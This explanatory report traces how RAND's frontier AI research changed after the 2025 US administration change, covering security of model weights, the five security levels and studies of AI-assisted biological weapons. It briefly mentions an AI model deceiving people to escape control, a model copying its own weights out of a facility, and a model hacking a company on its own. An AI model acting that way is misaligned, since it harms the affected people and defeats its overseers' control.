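# How RAND's research on frontier AI risk changed after the 2025 change of US administration

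## RAND's AI programme and the federal policy that changed in 2025

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. Its researchers have studied national security and domestic policy since the 1940s, often for the US government. In 2023 it began building a large programme on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risks here are harms on the scale of an engineered pandemic, a war between great powers or a loss of human control over AI systems.

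RAND staff also advised the Biden administration on Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Six months later, his administration published the AI Action Plan, which prioritised competitiveness and rivalry with China. Federal agencies fund much of RAND's research and are the main audience for its advice, so one might expect this reversal to affect what RAND published. The effect could be smaller because part of the AI work was funded by philanthropic gifts, which do not depend on who wins an election.

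### RAND's two centres

Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that RAND manages four federally funded research and development centres. These centres are private institutions that do research for government sponsors under long-term agreements, and RAND's four work on national and homeland security. According to *How We're Funded*, RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, including the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security, foreign ministries, universities and foundations. RAND says it uses philanthropic money to take on questions too big, complex or new for its clients.

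RAND does most of its work on catastrophic and AI risk in a division called RAND Global and Emerging Risks. In 2024, the division's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) housed RAND's frontier AI research, and its Meselson Center worked on reducing biological risk. RAND merged the two centres in October 2025 into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST).

AI and synthetic biology had been closely linked at RAND from the start. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, chose advances in these two fields as the threats to discuss in his testimony to the House intelligence committee. Jeff Alstott, who directed TASP, treated them as one problem in his Senate testimony of September 2023. He argued that AI lowers the skill required for a biological attack, while cheaper gene synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, widen access to the materials.

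Alstott organised his case for regulation around the stages of building and releasing a model. A company first gathers thousands of advanced chips in one place, then spends millions of dollars or more on a training run, then releases the model, either through a controlled online service or by publishing it whole. After publication, he said, nobody can stop the model from spreading. Three of his six recommendations therefore called for federal oversight of hardware, training and release. A fourth covered sharing safety problems, and the last two called for customer checks and screening in gene synthesis.

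Matheny and Alstott had both come from the government they were advising. Both had worked at the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the intelligence community's advanced research agency, which Matheny had run.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create a new law, so an order that imposes duties on private companies must be based on an existing statute. For the duties on AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

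*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, places those duties on companies that develop, or intend to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

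Each company had to keep the federal government informed about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them physically and digitally. It had to report who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and how it guarded them. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on these tests, the company had to report the results of any it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

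A developer cannot know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the drafters used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Alstott, who had proposed the 10²⁶ threshold to the Senate, described it as several times more than anyone had yet used on an AI system, so it was aimed at the next generation of models.

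Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total power of any cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running nonstop at that capacity, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. The order therefore covered the machines on which a company could train a reportable model in a matter of weeks.

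These provisions gave the government information but no power to block a training run or a release. Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He also ordered a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders and made its use a condition of federal research funding. Catastrophic risk was one part of a much longer document, whose eight principles also covered workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and international cooperation.

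### The dispute over RAND's part in the order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. According to DailyAI's summary, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the article linked the reporting requirements to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct charity and whose members often prioritise existential risks. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement. Critics objected that the focus on existential risks drew attention away from existing harms, such as racial bias and copyright infringement, and that this distraction suited the largest AI companies.

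DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that same month that the House science committee had written to express concern about how NIST was carrying out its duties under the order and how research from groups such as RAND might influence it. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a letter demanding documents (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He called AI safety a pretext for censorship, noted that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, and asked for the name of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he also demanded information on every federal grant or contract RAND had received for work on misinformation or AI since January 2021.

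RAND did not deny taking part. DailyAI quotes its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as responding that RAND exists to do research on important topics and share it with policymakers. According to Cruz, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz contrasted this with Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. How much of the text RAND wrote remains in dispute.

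Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Anyone can check this claim, since both texts are public.

| Alstott's recommendation, September 2023 | Section 4 of the order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Report computing clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips; require cybersecurity, and identity checks on anyone running a very large computation | Owners report large clusters; the Commerce Department proposes rules on foreign cloud customers only |
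| Require security against theft and leaks for models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protection they have; the order sets no required level |
| Independent assessment before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Developers report their own red-team results; nobody can hold a model back |
| A safe harbour in which companies and agencies share safety problems | No safe harbour; an advisory board on AI safety and security |
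| Identity checks on customers for gene synthesis services and machines | A framework that encourages customer screening, with federal research funding as the lever |
| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | Methods for screening sequences, with the same lever and no set length |

Cruz was right about which subjects the two texts shared, except for the safe harbour, but he overstated how closely their measures matched. Alstott wanted requirements and outside assessors, while Biden mostly asked for reports. Both texts, which appeared six weeks apart, use the figure 10²⁶. This supports Politico's account of close involvement but doesn't show who wrote which sentence. Cruz's letter is also not fully reliable as a source. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is a separate organisation funded mainly by Dustin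 Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The letter's date matters more than its accuracy for what came later. Four months before the change of administration, a leading Republican had already associated RAND with an order that his party wanted revoked. Cruz also quotes an April 2024 RAND paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, which warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

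### From revocation to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked the order, along with other Biden directives, through Executive Order 14148, as the White House (2025) confirmed in a message to Congress that March. Federal agencies had already spent more than a year acting on Biden's instructions, and revoking the order did not by itself undo what they had done. Trump addressed this in Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025. He told his advisers to review everything done under the old order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of a new policy of keeping and extending American dominance in AI, which was meant to make the economy more competitive, the country safer and people's lives better (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

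A public consultation followed on 6 February. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) invited comments of up to 15 pages by 15 March. It gave the administration's reason for the revocation, that Biden's order had hampered innovation through "burdensome government requirements". The long list of suggested topics still included risks, technical and safety standards, the security of AI systems against attack, and export controls, so an organisation that worked on dangers from AI could respond within its existing field.

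The administration released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It lists recommended actions for federal agencies but created no new laws or regulatory mandates, as the lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti noted. The text, held in an online AI policy archive as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars.

The pillar on innovation mainly aims to remove rules and speed up the use of AI. Agencies are to repeal regulations that hinder AI and consider withholding AI funds from states with restrictive rules of their own. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The pillar also actively encourages open-weight models. A second pillar covers infrastructure: faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid, American chip factories and better cybersecurity. The last pillar, on diplomacy and security,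 calls for exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on what reaches China.

### Catastrophic risk in the Plan

The Plan contains more provisions on catastrophic risk than its tone suggests, spread across all three pillars. Under the most direct of these, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, is to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The reasoning differs from that of 2023. The Plan argues that because American companies lead, dangers found in American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

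The Plan goes further on biosecurity than Biden did. Both administrations wanted federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Biden's order let suppliers show this by attestation, in effect a signed statement. Trump's officials asked for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation, and for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.

The Plan also assigns DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a programme on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. The Plan justifies this on the grounds that officers cannot rely on a system in war if nobody can predict its behaviour. Its reasons do not include the danger that Biden's drafters had written into their definition, a model that deceives people to escape their control.

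Two more sets of provisions cover subjects RAND had studied. To enforce chip export controls, officials are to explore features that reveal an advanced chip's location and to monitor countries through which smugglers might divert chips. To protect AI systems from theft and attack, agencies are to work with developers to guard against hackers and insiders, and to write standards for data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. The Plan names federally funded research and development centres as possible partners for writing those standards, and RAND manages four such centres.

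Companies no longer have to report their training runs, how they protect model weights or their test results, and owners no longer have to report computing clusters. The compute thresholds that triggered these duties have also gone. The new policy has no counterpart to the proposed reports on foreign customers who train large models in American clouds, or to the principles on equity and civil rights. Biden had wanted to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors", whereas the corresponding part of the Plan is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

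Federal policy changed again in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of frontier models. Developers may give the government early access to a new model, up to 30 days before release according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access to new models* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stressed that the order encourages this access but does not require it, and that it disclaims any licensing regime. In a statement from his office (2026), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the order a rehash of proposals from the 2023 order. His comparison overstates the likeness, since the duty to report has not come back. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* more usefully describes a move from AI safety, such as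 giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. Federal policy therefore varied within the period after January 2025. When RAND's papers appeared in the summer of 2026, the government was more interested in frontier risks than it had been a year earlier.

### A test for change

New vocabulary alone is poor evidence that a researcher has changed course. In 2023, under Biden, Alstott was already presenting AI as a threat to national security and promising the Senate that oversight would "bolster U.S. competitiveness", so a 2026 RAND paper that uses the same phrases may not reflect any change. The comparison therefore has to be based on four features of the argument rather than on its wording.

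This report compares RAND's publications on four points: the stated danger, meaning the harm to be prevented; its source, which might be a terrorist, a foreign state, a careless company or the AI system itself; the recommended remedy; and the intended reader, meaning the person or body being asked to act. A theme *continued* if RAND kept studying it with the same stated danger and the same kind of remedy. RAND *reframed* a theme if it kept studying it but changed the danger, its source, the remedy or the reader. A theme *faded* if RAND's frontier AI centres published clearly less on it or stopped making recommendations about it.

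The two administrations' documents provide examples. DNA screening continued, with the same danger (a synthetic pathogen), the same source (a malicious customer) and the same remedy (screening, now with stricter enforcement). The testing of frontier models was reframed, because foreign adversaries became the main concern and a partnership replaced the duty to report. Civil rights faded as a concern. Of the four features, the reader is the weakest evidence when it changes alone, since any policy institute will address whoever holds office.

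RAND puts its research reports through a formal quality review, and a long report can take many months from first draft to publication, so one published in early 2025 is mostly the work of 2024. The researchers had chosen the question, the method and usually the sponsor before the election, though they may have adjusted a preface or a recommendation afterwards. Testimony and short commentaries respond to events much faster. If RAND changed direction because of the new administration, the change should appear first in those short pieces, and in research reports only from late 2025. A shift already visible in a report from February 2025 probably has some other cause.

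## Protecting frontier AI models from theft and attack

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report how they protected their model weights, but it did not define good protection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published while the order was still in force, gave a detailed definition. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, had joined RAND from Google and now directs CAST. Jeff Alstott was one of his co-authors. The report is mainly for security teams at AI companies, but also for policymakers who deal with those companies.

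### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of data and many unpublished techniques. Reported training costs are $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights skips all of this, but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and the developer cannot restrict or monitor the thief's use of it.

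Weights are also easier to guard than other parts of an AI system. They fill terabytes of storage, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them, and most employees who use a model never need to read its weights in full. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. The study therefore covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excludes open-weight models because anyone can download them.

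### How RAND ranked attacks and attackers

Nevo's team interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, weak access controls, forgotten copies, eavesdropping, break-ins, compromised suppliers, and bribery or extortion of staff. A few are specific to AI, such as querying a model many times to imitate it. A company that defends well against one kind of attack is still exposed to the others.

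The team then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. For each class, experts scored each route from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The team placed the defence against each route in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use that route.

Eight of the 38 routes were feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, which consist largely of state hackers. The evidence is also thinnest for these classes, because states' operations rarely become public. Experts mostly agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed about states. The scores for the top classes are therefore rough pooled judgements, as the paper acknowledges.

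### The five security levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
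| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL3 shows how the measures work together. Suppose an engineer with a grudge wants to sell a model to a criminal gang. The company keeps the weights in centrally managed storage and has cut the number of people with access. The engineer may still be one of them, but can use the weights only through software designed to make copying hard. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Staff and automated systems watch for unusual activity, and the security team has planted decoys that no honest employee would touch. An elite outside team has already tested the system by posing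 as a rogue insider. If one layer of protection fails, a second, independent layer still protects the weights.

Experts disagreed about how far to cut access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed even more about the top security levels. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. It did not recommend which level companies should aim for.

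### Two arguments for the same measures

One argument for securing weights is that a criminal or terrorist group that steals a capable model can strip out its safeguards and use it to plan an attack. Nevo made this case in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk with Dan Lahav, who also co-wrote the 2024 report. According to its summary (Nevo, 2025), they argued that without security, attackers could easily bypass safety measures, and they also stressed national security.

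The other argument is that the model is a national asset. If Chinese hackers copy an American model, China gets cheaply what an American company spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and the United States loses part of its lead. Isolated storage, vetted staff and hardware limits on output help against both gangs and foreign intelligence services, so researchers can switch arguments and still recommend the same measures.

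The two arguments sometimes lead to different conclusions. SL3 would address much of the worry about criminals and terrorists, but keeping weights from China takes SL4 or SL5. The arguments also differ on open-weight models. Publishing a dangerous model is as bad as losing it to a thief if the concern is misuse, but it may help national advantage, because foreign companies would then build on American technology. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the Trump administration cited the geostrategic value of open models for this kind of reason.

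The 2024 baseline contained both arguments. It included concerns about unrestricted abuse of stolen models and repeated an FBI director's remark implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. References to China in later papers therefore do not by themselves show a change of direction.

### Who should make companies act

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how the government and the industry could get developers to adopt strong security, a question the 2024 report had set aside. They compared American compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security field between January and March 2025, using the five levels as a reference point.

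They found that an effective regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way of checking compliance and a means of enforcing it. They then described four options for policymakers and industry leaders:

- Congress could pass a law requiring developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government penetration tests and penalties up to suspension of operations.
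- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard.
- Companies could set up their own certification body, which would audit members and could expel them.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence about threats and staff vetting.

The legal mandate would give the most security and impose the heaviest burden, while self-regulation would rank lowest on both. The paper did not recommend one option over the others. It suggested that government-led rules may be justified if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if they take a more measured view.

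The first option is stricter than anything in Biden's order. The paper also sketches risk tiers based on the computing power used in training, similar to the thresholds Trump had just revoked. RAND still discussed regulation in 2025, but it presented a mandate as one choice among several, whereas Alstott had recommended one outright in 2023.

The report also cites rivalry with China as a reason to be cautious about strict requirements, which might slow American developers and give an advantage to Chinese competitors that do not face similar rules. The researchers started their interviews in the month Trump took office, so they had probably designed the study before they knew what his AI policy would be.

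### A federal programme and secure data centres

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argued more openly in national terms. The essay, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is undated, but it links to articles from April 2025, so he finished it after the change of administration.

Nevo's stated aim was to protect "America's strategic AI assets" from theft, tampering and sabotage. He began with AI's growing role in the economy, defence and software development, then proposed tasks for many federal bodies. DARPA would develop ways to prove that software is secure. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would run mock attacks on important AI systems every quarter. The Departments of Defense and Energy would test small secure facilities, then lead construction of government-owned data centres at SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

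He expected companies to underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because spending heavily puts them behind competitors. He proposed that the government develop the tools now and decide later whether to require their use. He argued that this would not in itself slow AI progress. That argument suited an administration that wanted faster development and fewer rules.

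He still made the argument about misuse. He criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

Nevo said in a July 2026 interview, RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), that RAND had given the US government and AI companies recommendations for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. He did not name the study, but he was probably referring to the work in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which came out twelve days later.

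The paper proposes an engineering design for an SL5 facility for inference, which means running a model that a company has already trained. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. The most sensitive components are checked with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design does what its specification requires. The design keeps features to a minimum so that there is less to attack and to prove correct.

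Such a facility has limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. The paper accepts that this makes it unsuitable for most purposes, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says that builders could start today with proven technology, although in 2024 RAND had judged SL5 impossible for the time being. The assessments differ partly because the 2024 one was about companies that train models and serve them to the public over the internet, and the new facility would do neither. The claim that proven technology is enough still has to be tested in practice, since the next step is detailed design and prototyping.

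By then, the government was working on the same problem. In July 2026, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) described threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and made basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security data centres. Other specialists, including Thiergart and Tzfati, published the first revision of a standard for RAND's highest security level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which credits the term to RAND's 2024 report.

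RAND also helped to write *AI Security Priorities: A Field-Wide Agenda* (2026), on what the field should do first. Its co-authors came from the security company Irregular and other organisations, and drew on more than 20 experts from AI companies, industry, government and universities. According to Irregular's summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the measures with the best return for their cost were basic ones the field still lacks, such as shared resources, common ways of assessing security and procedures for responding to incidents. The most important measures tended to need large partnerships between companies and government, or deep technical research, and many were also among the hardest to carry out. The paper is meant for policymakers, individual companies and anyone else who can act on it.

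### From weights to know-how

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, asking what it would take to protect them from each class of attacker. Using expert consultations and a literature review, they identified 44 ways such insights can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. Their main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of it. The report is written for companies and policymakers and, like the 2024 report, does not recommend a level to them.

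The summary puts national advantage first. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, so a rival who stole the right techniques could save years of work. The summary then adds that some insights might make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain. This order makes sense because a criminal gang with a stolen training method would usually still need enormous computing power to use it, while a rival state might already have that power.

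RAND was also partly following a plan it had published under Biden when it took up the new subject. In 2024, Nevo and his co-authors had called for research on protecting the parts of AI systems beyond their weights.

### What models can do in a cyberattack

To choose a security level, a company needs to know how dangerous its model is. In 2024 Nevo's team described this kind of assessment as a young field and left it to others. CAST now does some of it. RAND says the centre's AI security research includes both protecting frontier systems and assessing their cybersecurity capabilities, which hackers could use to attack others.

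In the July 2026 interview, Nevo said he thought models able to carry out a complete cyberattack might spread widely within a year. Such a model could compromise a whole business network by itself, and the person directing it would need no skill. He called cyberattacks the most imminent risk from AI, though not necessarily the worst, and expected attackers to benefit before defenders caught up. He pointed out that a frontier model had hacked an outside company on its own that week.

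He gave no probability for the forecast, which requires a model to become capable enough and criminals to then get hold of it. The incident he mentioned is evidence for the first. Good security can delay the second only while every capable model is private, because criminals can download any open-weight model that reaches the same level.

Rapid technical progress explains this new work better than the change of president does. Nevo said that when RAND began evaluating models three years earlier, the models "couldn't really do much". In the interview, he worried about cybercriminals around the world and did not mention China.

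### A continued theme in a friendlier climate

RAND's research on model security stayed much the same on all four features of the test. The threats are still criminals, insiders and foreign states, and RAND had already defined the top two security levels by the threat from state hackers in 2024. It still recommends the same set of levels, and now has an engineering design for the highest, SL5. Its readers include more federal agencies than before, but Alstott had taken the subject to Congress in 2023, and RAND's researchers already expected in 2024 that SL5 would require government help.

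Whether the danger RAND describes has changed is the hardest question to judge. The argument about national advantage has become more prominent, most clearly in Nevo's short 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress. A response to the new administration should appear first in this kind of publication, and the essay on its own could reasonably be called a reframing. But Nevo kept the argument about mass casualties in it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the argument about dangerous capabilities in 2026. RAND gave more weight to one of its two existing arguments without dropping the other. The conclusion would be different if RAND had stopped caring about SL3, the security level for criminals and terrorists.

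RAND's research on model security changed less than its reception did. R Street welcomed the Action Plan for making cybersecurity a foundational priority, and NIST's draft on data centres followed a year later. But there was more support for technical standards than for legal duties, and the 2023 reporting duties did not return.

### What security against theft leaves out

Critics can object that none of this stops a company from misusing its own model, or a model from causing harm while its developer still holds it. The 2024 report accepted this limit, describing misuse through legitimate access as important but outside its scope.

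Some of the measures help with these problems. Requiring several people to approve sensitive operations makes it harder for a small group inside a company to use a model in secret. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building would obstruct both a thief and a model trying to copy its own weights elsewhere. But the company's leaders control these systems and can relax them. A model can also do damage without escaping, as in the hacking incident Nevo described, which involved no theft of weights.

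Other safeguards depend on security. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not protect against a thief who has a copy and can remove that training. Security is necessary but not sufficient, and RAND researchers have studied other measures separately. For example, in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts about legal and policy measures against harms that include loss of human control.

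RAND's continued work on preventing theft is weak evidence about what happened to its advice on restraining developers. Protecting model weights also protects a company's property and the country's lead, so an administration opposed to regulation had reasons to welcome that work. It had far less reason to welcome Alstott's 2023 proposal that outside assessors should be able to hold back an unsafe model.

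## AI and biological weapons

RAND wanted to protect model weights from theft partly because a terrorist group might use a stolen model to plan a mass-casualty attack. RAND's answer to whether a model would help such a group changed. In January 2024, its researchers found no sign that language models improved plans for a biological attack. By the end of 2025, two RAND authors were arguing that models already on the market increased the risk of biological weapons.

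A biological weapon is designed to spread a disease-causing organism or a toxin. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain materials, make and test the weapon, and release it without getting caught. AI could help with several of these steps. Chatbots explain published science in plain words, while specialised biological AI tools generate designs for new proteins and genetic sequences or predict how a virus might mutate.

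### A test of attack planning

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked researchers to play attackers and write a plan. They formed 15 teams of three, called cells, and wrote four scenarios with different attackers, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. Twelve cells made up the main experiment. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

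Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores. The researchers combined each plan's biological and operational scores by taking the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This gives a plan that is very weak in one respect a lower score than the ordinary average would. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its combined score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

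Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those written with the internet alone. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly two-thirds of the time (p = 0.64). None of the 12 plans reached the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

The experiment was too small to exclude a modest benefit from AI. Its published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, and only four cells worked without a model. Who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had access to AI. Two additional cells, whose members knew little about biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third, made up of language-model experts, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. But its members earned their biology score mainly by reading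 published research, and only four judges scored their plan, without holding the discussion that had lowered the other cells' scores by more than half a point on average.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The result therefore depends on the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. It also covers only planning, and laboratory work would probably be harder. For this reason, Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND may have overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Mouton's team was more careful in the report itself, writing that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker and advising others to keep watching.

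### The case that models already raise the risk

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They disputed an assumption behind many reassuring safety tests, that building a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot easily put into words. If this assumption is true, a system that mostly produces text can't give novices the skills they lack.

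Their main counterexample was a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also reviewed past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. From these cases they listed what a person needs to get right in a technical project, and argued that a language model can describe those things. They then held dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a task they used as a test case for other viruses.

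The two RAND papers can both be right because they cover different questions. Mouton's team asked whether a model helped beyond what the internet already provides, and compared groups with and without one. Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model could describe the work correctly, and had no control group. A model that accurately repeated what is already in a library would do well on their test but make no difference in Mouton's. Brent and McKelvey also used models that were about a year newer, at a time when models were improving quickly.

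Neither study observed anyone making anything in a laboratory. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can follow difficult written procedures, but it involved chemistry, and working with live viruses may demand other skills. Brent and McKelvey's evidence is stronger for the claim that models can give good instructions than for the claim in their title. Their conclusion also became milder between versions. In the working version of June 2025, they said that it might already be too late to put better tests into use. In the summary of the final version, from December, they supported better tests and added that broader measures may still be necessary.

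The change of administration does not explain this shift well. McKelvey had already co-written *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* before Trump took office. The article opened by describing tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. A paper on the dangers of mostly American models also did not suit a government that wanted to remove obstacles to AI.

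### Biological tools and the agents that operate them

RAND also worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to build the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which RAND announced in its autumn 2025 newsletter. The researchers surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available specialised tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most capable for detailed study. They assessed what each could do, how someone might misuse it, how easily people could get it and how mature the technology was.

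The researchers rated 13 tools red, a high priority for safeguards, and 15 amber, which calls for a case-by-case review. So about half of the shortlist needed some attention, but the proportion among all 1,100 tools is probably much lower, because the shortlist was made up of the most advanced ones. Many of the highest-risk tools were fully open source. The researchers advised developers to assess a tool before building and releasing it, and funders to pay for proportionate safeguards.

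Because an index of this kind goes out of date quickly, RAND is developing a continuously updated successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will see more detail. Developers will get a calculator for rating their own tools and finding voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

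Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, because powerful tools are more dangerous if non-specialists can operate them. The agents, language models that can carry out tasks with other software, could choose biological tools and manage the first steps of using them, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. These abilities fall well short of designing a weapon, and the researchers called for separate tests of how well the agents can design.

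RAND has also tried to make such testing cheaper. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade models' instructions for common laboratory procedures. The results suggested that a model can give relevant instructions, but the team wanted to check the grader's accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions.

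### Open-weight models

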